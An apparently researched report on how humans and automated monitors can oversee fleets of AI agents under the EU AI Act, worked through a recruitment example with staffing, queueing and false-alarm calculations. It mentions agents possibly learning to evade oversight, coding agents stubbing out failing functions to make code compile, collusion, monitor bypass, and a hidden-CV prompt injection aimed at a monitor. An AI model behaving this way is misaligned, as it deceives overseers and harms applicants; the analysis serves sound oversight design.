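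A low ranking may be hard to correct in time. If recruiters open only the top ten files, the applicant in 40th place has lost the job without receiving any message. The overseer can correct the ranking only until the recruiters start calling candidates, perhaps that same afternoon. The firm can sometimes reverse a rejection. If a reviewer finds the mistake the next morning, the firm can apologise and put the applicant back in the running while the post is open, but three weeks later it probably cannot. So the firm would need to work out how long it has to correct each kind of action, and it might have to hold some low rankings as well as some rejections.

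A fixed list of actions that need live intervention can also fail because agents may learn to avoid the listed actions. Nannini and colleagues identify a risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, produces agents that evade oversight. For example, if rejections trigger a delay and low rankings do not, an agent rewarded for clearing applications quickly might learn to rank unwanted applicants last instead of rejecting them. Some agents would also fail to comply whatever the schedule of human review, since Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

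Even so, this reading fits the text better than a general duty to watch live. It gives effect to the proportionality rule, explains why Article 14 mentions both overriding and reversing, and keeps the special rule on biometrics from being redundant. It still requires live intervention where a later correction would be useless.

Data protection law already applies, and it may require a person to be involved in some rejections anyway. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

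### Limits set in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) moves much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. Its example is an agent that handles professional correspondence for the head of a research group. Over a week, the agent declines various meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot already being taken. But most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would object if she saw the pattern. Approving every refusal herself would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and checking the totals periodically would be too coarse to protect what she cares about.

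So she writes down in advance what the agent must respect, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the delegation and which of them take priority, and the limits of the agent's authority, such as which tools and data it may use. It also lists the values and commitments the agent should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the escalation triggers, which are the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a person. After a run, or when a trigger fires, she reads the logs and the agent's justifications, revises the agenda and starts again.

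At the recruitment firm, an agenda might state that employment gaps do not count against an applicant. It might also forbid the agent to reject applicants whose foreign certificates it cannot identify, and require a person to step in if rejections in any age group rise by more than a stated margin. A document alone would achieve little, so Baum and colleagues also rely on training the agent to respond to the agenda, on restrictions inside the agent, such as gates on particular tools, and on outside safeguards, such as runtime monitors.

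Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14(4). Checking the logs against the agenda helps a person monitor the system, an agenda expressed as reasons helps her interpret its output, and the power to change the agenda, together with the outside safeguards, helps her override and stop it. One objection is that Article 14(1) requires oversight while the system is in use, and rules written beforehand are only preparation. Baum and colleagues partly avoid this objection by including repeated inspection and revision. They also keep live intervention for the cases that the triggers catch, and present advance limits as a complement to it.

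Advance limits suit the ranking well, because the firm can inspect a batch, notice that the agent undervalues some qualification, and amend the agenda before recruiters use the list. Such limits could also have prevented the rejection, but only if somebody had foreseen that kind of case. After the rejection is sent, the applicant can get an explanation and perhaps a second look, and the firm can improve the rule for later applicants. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the agenda owes the applicant that explanation even if she did nothing wrong. They mean a moral obligation and do not address compensation.

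Their account does not yet cover the recruitment firm, because it deals with one person supervising one or more agents and excludes cases where several people share the oversight or an organisation is the supervisor. They also leave open whether writing such an agenda might modify the system so substantially that the deployer becomes a provider. They think that current agents do not meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that, if advance limits prove necessary for effective oversight, organisations should defer high-risk uses of agents until the conditions can be met.

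### What the European Data Protection Supervisor adds

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. Its publisher, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, states that the paper offers no legal interpretation. The paper is therefore good support for the value of live intervention, but not for the claim that Article 14 always requires it.

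Following a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS paper sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to overrule them, and intentions that fit the role. A person can watch every action live and still fail to meet several of these conditions. Public employment offices in Poland, for example, used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had the authority to change the result. The EDPS reports that heavy workloads and unclear guidelines made this difficult, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

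The condition about intentions matters especially in recruitment. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The researchers found no tendency among participants to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who had to approve each of the recruitment firm's rejections before it was sent could easily approve discriminatory ones too.

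The EDPS accepts that live review of every decision is often impractical at high volume and that organisations may review a sample instead. But a reviewer may find harm only after it has occurred, and people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. The EDPS therefore recommends representative samples and more review where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

In May 2026 the EDPS followed up with a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The list includes a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also includes independent checks by more than one person for any decision with legal effects or a high impact on individuals, which goes well beyond the two-person rule in the AI Act. The checklist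 is not a test of legal compliance, and the recruitment firm is not an EU institution. But if the firm reviewed 10% of its rejections, the sampling rate the EDPS gives as an example, it would need 32 full-time reviewers to do 7,680 reviews a day.

The EDPS also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production. By that standard, an agent is not fit for use if a firm holds all its rejections for approval and reviewers overturn many of them. But the firm will soon question the expense of reviewers who overturn almost none.

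### The draft standard

A harmonised standard may settle some of these questions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write such standards at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows one, its system is generally presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described it as a confidential working draft that had not yet entered public enquiry, the stage at which people outside the drafting committee can comment. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

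While the draft is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether it requires a live view, a record of each action or neither. Nannini and colleagues reason that any standard on Article 14 has to address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps on its own, but they infer this from the Act, not from the draft. They also mention a prediction by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati are also pessimistic about the Act, but both are associates of that organisation, so their view is not independent of its prediction.

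The standard will mainly affect vendors, because Article 14 is about design. The recruitment firm will notice the effects in the product it buys, such as whether rejections go out at once or wait in a queue where someone can block them. If the standards bodies meet their target, vendors will have about a year to change their products before the duties begin for recruitment.

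## Why people cannot follow many fast agents at once

A person can intervene live only if they see the action in time. The argument that people cannot do this for a large group of agents has four premises:

- An agent acts faster than a person can review what it does.
- Running agents in parallel multiplies the actions to review.
- Reviewers pay less attention as the load grows.
- Some actions do harm before a late reviewer gets to them.

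If these claims hold, nobody can prevent harm by following everything the agents do, though people might still be able to follow a smaller selection of actions. The argument also treats the number and speed of the agents as fixed. The deployer chooses both, so following everything may be possible but too expensive. Most measurements of agents at work come from software engineering, which the high-risk duties will usually not cover when they begin in December 2027.

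### How many reviewers the agents would need

The number of reviewers needed to keep up equals the rate at which actions arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. The recruitment firm's 200 agent copies take 6.67 consequential actions a second. If each review takes 45 seconds, the firm needs 6.67 × 45 = 300 people reviewing without a pause.

A reviewer can do little more in 45 seconds than open an applicant's file and compare it with the agent's stated reason. The firm would need 800 people to spend two minutes on every action. With only ten, each person could spend a second and a half per action.

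One reviewer cannot keep up with even one copy of the agent, because it acts every 30 seconds and each review takes 45. Each copy therefore needs one and a half reviewers, and the number needed rises in proportion to the number of copies running in parallel.

### Why a fully occupied team falls behind

Three hundred reviewers would not be enough in practice, because actions arrive unevenly. Reviewers who are idle in a quiet minute cannot save that time for the next burst. The busier they are on average, the less spare time they have to clear one backlog before another builds up.

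For a single reviewer with randomly varying arrivals and review times, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts as

wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × review time,

where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 45-second reviews, an action waits three minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. The wait is about 14 minutes at 95% and 74 minutes at 99%. At 100% there is no stable average, and the queue keeps growing.

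A large team that shares one queue does much better, because somebody is usually about to finish. If the recruitment firm had 310 reviewers, the same model would give an average wait of a few seconds. But the model assumes that actions arrive independently, which may not be true if all the copies of one agent start on a new batch of applicants at nine o'clock. The team also has little spare capacity. If 25 of the 310 reviewers are ill, the remaining 285 fall behind by 1,200 actions an hour. By the end of the day, 9,600 actions are waiting, and the last one would wait about 25 minutes.

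Any of these waits defeats real-time human supervision unless the firm holds each email until a reviewer reaches it.

### How many agents one person can manage

Researchers who study how one person controls several robots approach the problem from the other side. They estimate the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can manage, as

fan-out = (time a robot works acceptably alone ÷ attention time) + 1.

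The attention time is how long the person must then spend on the robot before it can continue. The extra one is the robot the person is attending to while the others run.

If a coding agent works for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of a programmer's time, the fan-out is 45 ÷ 5 + 1, so one programmer could manage ten such agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that in the longest sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes within three months. If each stop needed five minutes of attention, that would raise the fan-out from about six to about ten.

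This is probably too optimistic. Those were the longest sessions, and even if an agent can run for 45 minutes, it may not be safe to leave it alone that long. The programmer also needs time to remember what each agent was doing. If that raises the attention time to ten minutes, the fan-out drops from ten to 5.5, without counting the times when two agents need help at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to.

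The formula gives a much lower fan-out for the recruitment firm if every consequential action needs approval. A screening agent might work for hours without help, but it takes a consequential action every 30 seconds. If it then waits 45 seconds for a reviewer, the fan-out is 30 ÷ 45 + 1, or about 1.7, and 200 copies need 120 reviewers. That is fewer than 300 only because the agents are idle during each review, so they complete one action every 75 seconds instead of every 30. The firm loses 60% of its output, and each action still takes 45 seconds of a reviewer's time.

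### Two examples from software engineering

Some companies already run far more than 200 agents at once. Anthropic published figures about its own operations in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the platform Anthropic uses most. Software screened every action before the agents carried it out, and analysed more than a billion decisions that month.

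A billion decisions in a month is about 373 a second. Spending 45 seconds checking each one would take 12.5 million hours, a month's work for about 78,000 full-time staff. Many of the decisions are probably trivial, but even at five seconds each, Anthropic would need almost 9,000 people. On these figures, each agent made only about one decision every 80 seconds, so the load came mostly from the number of agents.

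*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni, gives the same totals, but both articles rely on Anthropic's own count. Neither explains what counts as one decision, and the agents counted may not be exactly the ones that made the billion decisions. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements. The figures show that the company doesn't have people follow each action, but they don't show that people couldn't do so.

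Bun, a JavaScript toolkit owned by Anthropic, provides a more detailed example. In a July 2026 account, one engineer describes using about 50 automated workflows to rewrite its 535,496 lines of code in another programming language over 11 days. As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. At peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and in the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds. At an assumed careful reading speed of 500 lines an hour, keeping up with the peak would take 156 people.

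The engineer supervised the process instead of reading every line. Before the agents started, they spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and later read the resulting guide. During the run, they read the workflows' outputs and edited the workflows' instructions when something went wrong. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change, and a test suite with a million assertions checked the finished program.

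About two minutes into the first full run, the agents began to interfere with one another. One set aside its unsaved work, another restored it, and then an agent ran a command that discards unsaved changes. The engineer changed the workflow to forbid such commands and resumed it. If someone had instead reviewed the traces the next morning, they would have found hours of spoiled work. Later, when told to make the code compile, the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The engineer changed one instruction, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

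So one person can steer 64 agents by looking for recurring faults, even without reading most of their actions. But those agents were working on a separate copy of the code, so the engineer could discard bad work before any user relied on it. The recruitment firm's agents would act directly on real applicants, taking 800 consequential actions in two minutes.

### How much people notice when they approve actions

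Staffing calculations assume that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action will recognise it. Some of the best data on this comes from Claude Code, which for a long time asked users by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that the requests led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

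Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different method.

An experiment in the same publication tested attention directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

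About 17% of testers refused a dangerous command that appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused one that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain some of this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would also explain part of the decline. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start.

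People may not do as badly elsewhere. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and the requests interrupted a programming task they were trying to finish, whereas the recruitment firm could hire people who did nothing but review. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Still, the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, while a discriminatory rejection can look quite ordinary.

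Data from real use is consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, a model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, someone working on a risky production system might have kept manual approval.

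Many users also avoid permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and for most of them the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. If a recruitment firm required a separate click for every rejection, its staff would probably want a button that approves them all. If the firm provided one, its records would still show human approval for each rejection.

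### Why overseers get worse at overseeing

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. The position paper applies other researchers' work on automation to agents, so it is more useful for understanding why oversight fails than for estimating how often.

Part of the explanation is that people struggle to stay vigilant, that is, to keep noticing rare signals over a long period. A reviewer who has just approved 500 sound rankings has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Automation bias makes this worse, and people are also more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own.

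Over time, supervisors also become less able to step in, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. A recruiter who stops reading CVs because the agents read them may, after a year or two, no longer know which foreign certificates are equivalent to a local degree, even though agents are likely to pass such cases to her.

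Agents produce much more to track than earlier systems that gave one prediction at a time. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it gives them, its changing plans and its exchanges with other components. An overseer has to connect these across many steps, and the written reasoning may not reflect what caused an action. Experienced developers cope by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are sensible most of the time but fail in the unusual cases that the overseer is there to catch.

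The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from checking an agent. They also rely on developers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay engaged. Both kinds of evidence support the concern, but neither shows how quickly a reviewer's judgement would decline or whether it would recover after a break.

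Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans. These are harder to scrutinise, so approval becomes an even worse measure of quality. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not observed the whole loop in a working product.

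Even so, they want to keep live human oversight. They argue that nobody can list every possible failure in advance, that testing agents thoroughly is too expensive for most deployments, and that reviewing finished outputs misses errors. People therefore have to assess agents while they run, and developers and deployers have to make that possible.

### Remedies and what they cost

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The first, strategic friction, makes people think before they approve. At the recruitment firm, reviewers could record their own view of an applicant before seeing the agent's. Another, decision design, reserves reviewers' attention for the choices that need it, for instance by letting them assess related actions as a batch.

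Behavioural monitoring checks whether reviewers are still reviewing. The firm might plant known errors among the rejections and count how many its staff find, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It might also look for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse to rate staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without paying more attention.

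Training would include screening some applicants without AI, so that recruiters keep the skill. Workload rules would require breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts. Under role design, reviewers would be people with the right expertise who gain nothing from approving. A firm that paid reviewers by the number of cases they cleared would not meet that last condition.

Many of these measures lengthen the review or reduce the hours that each person can work, so the firm needs more reviewers. If writing down an independent view raised the average review from 45 seconds to two minutes, the firm would need 800 reviewers instead of 300. If those reviewers also spent a quarter of their time on breaks, training and unassisted screening, it would need about 1,070. Only the measures that reduce the number of decisions, such as batch review, reduce the number of reviewers needed.

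Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions within a plan already under way. Claude Code's users do seem to be adapting, but largely by approving more requests and writing rules that stop the requests from appearing. Better explanations may not solve the problem either, because a person still has to read them, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong action more convincing.

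Some of the proposals are new, and Mitchell and colleagues call for research to evaluate such measures, so it is uncertain how far the 13.6% figure would rise if a deployer used all of them. Planted errors are probably the most useful place to start, because a firm could use them to measure the effect of the proposals on its own reviewers.

### Whether "infeasible" only means "costly"

Deployers decide how many agents to run and how fast. Nobody forces the recruitment firm to run 200 copies, and if it cannot supervise them it could run 20. It could also make each copy wait five minutes between consequential actions, or ask people to approve only the rejections. These choices would change the number of reviewers over an eight-hour day as follows:

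| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Reviewers at 45 seconds each | Reviewers at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 copies, every consequential action | 192,000 | 300 | 800 |
| 200 copies, rejections only | 76,800 | 120 | 320 |
| 20 copies, every consequential action | 19,200 | 30 | 80 |
| 200 slowed copies, every consequential action | 19,200 | 30 | 80 |
| 20 copies, rejections only | 7,680 | 12 | 32 |

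The objection is right that following every action isn't strictly impossible, and it may still be profitable. If a recruiter needs six minutes to screen an applicant by hand but only two to check an agent's screening, the agent still saves two thirds of the labour. The saving disappears only when checking takes about as long as doing the work, which depends on the task.

Slowing the agents or running fewer of them doesn't reduce the review time per applicant, though. Reviewing the 192,000 actions at 45 seconds each takes 2,400 hours, whether the agents perform them in a day or over two weeks. Running 20 copies or slowing the copies down requires fewer reviewers because the agents process a tenth as many applicants in the same time. A firm with a fixed number of applicants would only spread the same work over more days.

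A lower speed still improves safety even if nobody reads each action. If the agents develop a fault and are stopped ten minutes later, 200 copies at full speed will have taken 4,000 consequential actions, compared with 400 for 20 copies. Recruitment can usually tolerate the delay, since few applicants are harmed by hearing a day later, but an agent defending a computer network against an attack may not be able to wait.

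Hiring more reviewers also cannot easily make up for limited attention. If each reviewer caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, and reviewers made their mistakes independently, two of them would catch about 25%, and it would take 16 to catch 90%. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they tend to overlook the same things. A firm could therefore pay people to review every action and still miss most of the harmful ones, unless it also made the reviews much better.

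Approving only irreversible actions is the most promising of these options because it gives people fewer and more important decisions. Anthropic already recommends something similar for Claude Code. Edits inside a project proceed without a check because a programmer can undo them, but Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The engineer who keeps three or four sessions open also goes back to approving individual actions when the work affects other teams.

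This works less well in recruitment. The firm would still have at least 76,800 rejections a day to approve, and a person or program would have to decide which low rankings also needed approval. Software could narrow the selection further, but it would introduce its own errors.

The firm could instead hold rejections until it had a full list for each vacancy. With 300 names per list, there would be 256 lists a day, and reviewing each for 20 minutes would occupy 11 people. A reviewer would have only four seconds per applicant, too little to judge individual cases. But she might notice that the list included nearly everyone with an employment gap, a pattern she could easily miss if she approved the same rejections one at a time, even if they arrived slowly.

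None of this excuses the firm if it runs 200 copies and nobody can stop a wrongful rejection. Once the duties apply, Article 26(2) will require the firm to give its overseers the necessary support, and running fewer copies is one way to do that.

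## How automated monitoring works and how often it errs

An automated monitor can check 192,000 consequential actions a day, so a firm that wants every action checked will probably need one. How much it helps depends on what information it receives, when it runs and how often it is wrong. Most published designs come from coding agents and chatbots, which are usually not high-risk uses. No recruitment firm will have to monitor under Article 26 before December 2027.

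### One rejection, step by step

Suppose one copy of the recruitment firm's agent fails to find an applicant's Brazilian engineering diploma in a qualifications database and writes a tool call to email her a rejection. The monitor sits between the agent and the mail server, so it receives the call first.

The monitor first adds the call to the trace, along with the time, the copy of the agent that made it and the steps that led to it. Those steps include the failed search, the only step that distinguishes this rejection from any other.

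The monitor then applies fixed rules, which always give the same answer to the same input. One rule might check that the email is going to the applicant whose file the agent has open, and another might check that this copy of the agent is allowed to send rejections. These rules take almost no computing power and are enough to decide many actions. In Claude Code, for example, actions that only read files proceed without further checks. Anthropic has also defined a category of actions that the monitor is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

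Next, the monitor scores how unusual the action is. For example, this copy may have rejected 34 of its last 40 applicants, while other copies working on the same vacancy each rejected about 24 out of 40. The copy may have received weaker applicants, so an unusual pattern normally raises the score but does not decide the case on its own.

An AI model then judges the action in context. It might compare the reason in the email, "no relevant degree", with the CV and the failed search, and conclude that the agent had treated an unknown diploma as a missing one. Fixed rules and statistics would not easily catch this mistake.

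Before its monitor judges a coding action, Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which might make a dangerous step look reasonable, and the results of the agent's tool calls, which might contain instructions that an attacker has planted. The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic restored the removed text, the monitor got worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions.

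This approach would not work for the rejection, because the CV is a tool result, and a monitor that never reads it cannot distinguish a fair rejection from an unfair one. But if the monitor does read the CV, an applicant could try to influence it with hidden text such as "this candidate must not be rejected". Anthropic uses a separate check to scan tool results for planted instructions and warn the agent about them. The recruitment firm would need something similar to protect its monitor.

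The monitor now has several scores and must reach one decision. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, treat each score as the probability that the action breaks a particular rule. They calculate the chance that it breaks at least one as

combined score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If the check for unusual patterns gives 0.1 and the AI model gives 0.3, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor would stop the email.

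The formula assumes that breaking one rule doesn't make breaking another more likely, and it becomes oversensitive as rules are added. Thirty rules that each score 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.79. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also say that scores in current systems often indicate the seriousness of a concern rather than a tested probability, so the firm would have to find a workable threshold by trial. They recommend first running new rules in a mode that records alarms without acting on them.

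If the score is below the threshold, the email goes out. Otherwise the monitor can block it, pause it until the agent has done something else, such as searching a second database, or escalate it to a person. In Claude Code, a blocked agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software prompts the user. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* explains how a paused agent can save its state and resume later. It also advises developers of cybersecurity agents to refuse an action if the reviewer does not answer in time. If the recruitment firm adopted that rule, a broken monitor would stop all its rejections, which would be inconvenient but harm few applicants.

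A monitor in the wrong place can also miss an action. In OpenAI's software for building agents, checks on the user's input run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the final output run only for the last. A sub-agent in the middle could send a rejection without triggering either, so OpenAI recommends attaching a check to the tool itself. Anthropic checks both the task that a lead agent hands to a sub-agent and the work that comes back. The first check is necessary because an instruction the lead agent invented looks to the sub-agent like an order from the user.

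### Holding the action or checking alongside it

So far the email has waited for the monitor to finish, but a monitor can also run alongside the agent. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a technical page for the same software, input checks run in parallel by default. This keeps delays short, but the agent may already have used its tools, possibly causing harm, when a check flags a problem. Developers can instead make the agent wait until the check is complete.

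Suppose a check takes two seconds. If the firm holds every consequential action until the check finishes, each copy acts every 32 seconds instead of every 30, and the firm loses about 6% of its output. Running the check in parallel avoids that loss, but an email that leaves in under a second will be sent before the check can raise an alarm. The alarm can still stop that copy before its next action.

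Slower checks leave more time for harm. With a five-minute check running in parallel, one copy takes ten more actions before the check can stop it. Developers may still accept this risk for their most thorough checks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning-based safety model in parallel to keep delays low.

The firm could also hold each rejection email in an outbox for an hour while the agent moves on to the next applicant, so that even a slow check would finish in time. This seems the best arrangement for rejections, which are rarely urgent. It doesn't work if the agent needs the result of an action before it can continue, such as a missing document it has requested from an applicant.

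Kaptein and colleagues point out that a firm can check actions only afterwards if its vendor provides logs but no way to intercept calls. Even when interception is possible, it can fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that cut off a chatbot's answer when it becomes harmful. During testing, one participant seemed to have defeated the system completely. The monitor had flagged the answer, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens, the word fragments a language model produces.

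### Harms that no single action reveals

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that real-time monitoring can find only problems that are immediately identifiable. They therefore consider it most suitable for enforcing clear rules, such as bans on certain activities, limits on tools, protection of sensitive information and caps on usage. Sending a rejection to the wrong person breaks a clear rule, but discrimination often shows up only across many cases.

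Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that continually looks for the job candidates who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens CVs, holds interviews, decides whom to hire and analyses how they perform. Bias in such an agent could be hard to identify and become entrenched, and its worst effects might be visible only across many companies. An employer could monitor its own agents carefully and still not see the full harm.

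In the recruitment firm's case, suppose the agents reject 60% of applicants without an employment gap and 70% of those with one. A monitor needs about 200 applicants from each group before that ten-point difference is twice the typical chance variation. If one rejected applicant in ten has a gap, the 200 copies together will handle 200 applicants with gaps in about nine minutes. A monitor with access to only one copy's actions would need more than three and a half working days to collect that many.

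Pooling the data helps a lot, but by then the agents have rejected 140 applicants with gaps. The difference is only a reason to investigate, because applicants with gaps may have applied for more competitive jobs.

Collusion is even harder to detect, because the evidence can be spread across several organisations. In an example from Chan and colleagues, agents coordinate to set high prices. One agent's behaviour may look harmless, and the warning sign is a correlation between many agents' prices. In recruitment, agents working for rival employers might settle on the same low salary offers. Each employer's monitor would record a plausible offer, and only someone with data from several employers could notice the match.

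Kaptein and colleagues try to close part of this gap with rules that cover whole sequences of actions. Each rule depends on which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. For speed, the monitor keeps a short summary of each task instead of rereading the whole trace at every step. The summary includes details such as the most sensitive data used so far and whether a person has approved anything.

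Such a rule could catch the Brazilian diploma case by forbidding an agent to reject a candidate after a failed qualification search unless it has tried again. The shared record also allows rules that depend on more than one agent's trace. In one of the paper's examples, a bank has to keep confidential deal information away from its traders. An agent on the advisory side reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, but the shared record shows the contact between them. The recruitment firm could use the same method to count rejections of people with employment gaps across all 200 copies and hold further rejections once the rate passed a limit.

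These rules still depend on someone foreseeing the sequence or choosing the right thing to count. Kaptein and colleagues warn that behaviour can drift gradually without any one step reaching the threshold, and that an agent able to write and run its own code may bypass the monitor. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops such a monitor. Kyvvu's shared record can lag when many agents run at once, and the monitor may then miss violations, which is a concern for a firm with 200 copies.

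### Why most alarms are false

Recall is the share of harmful actions that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. To know what share of alarms are real, the firm also needs the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the firm's consequential actions is harmful. Of the day's 192,000 actions, about 19 are harmful and 191,981 are harmless. A monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate then produces

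- 19.2 × 0.95 = 18 true alarms,
- 19.2 × 0.05 = 1 missed harmful action,
- 191,981 × 0.01 = 1,920 false alarms.

Only 18 of the 1,938 alarms (0.9%) are real. A reviewer would open more than 100 harmless cases for every harmful one, even though the monitor classifies 99% of all actions correctly. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | True alarms | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
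|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1 | 1,920 | 0.9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 19 | 0 | 1,920 | 1.0% |
| Recall falls to 50% | 10 | 10 | 1,920 | 0.5% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 18 | 1 | 192 | 8.7% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 18 | 1 | 19 | 49% |
| One action in 1,000 is harmful | 182 | 10 | 1,918 | 8.7% |

The false positive rate has by far the largest effect on the workload. At two minutes per alarm, the original 1,938 alarms take about 65 hours to handle, a day's work for eight people. A false positive rate of 0.1% would produce fewer alarms, and one person could handle them in seven hours.

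Recall matters more to the applicants. If it fell from 95% to 50%, ten harmful actions a day would get through instead of one, but the number of alarms would hardly change, so the firm could easily fail to notice. The firm also cannot improve both recall and the false-alarm rate just by moving the threshold, because raising it reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through.

Recall is difficult to measure too. The firm can estimate the false positive rate by reviewing a sample of alarms, nearly all of which will be false. But it can estimate recall only from harmful actions it has found without relying on the monitor, and a random sample of 2,000 actions would contain 0.2 of them on average. Finding 100 would mean reviewing about a million actions, which would take 33,000 hours. Even Anthropic had only 52 real examples of agents exceeding their instructions when it first published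 tests of its coding monitor. The firm would probably have to plant harmful actions itself, and these might be easier to recognise than real ones.

One miss a day is also only an average. A new fault could make many copies of an agent fail in the same way on the same day, and a monitor that missed the first failure would probably miss most of the others.

### A cheap check first

Using an AI model to examine every action thoroughly can be expensive. Two-stage checking runs a less expensive check on every action and a more expensive one only on the actions the first check flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, traces the approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation quickly rejected most examples that didn't contain the object.

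The average cost of checking an action is

cost = cheap check + share flagged × costly check.

If the cheap check costs a twentieth as much as the costly one and flags 10% of actions for the costly check, the average cost per action is 0.05 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.15 times that of the costly check. The firm saves 85% compared with using the costly check on every action.

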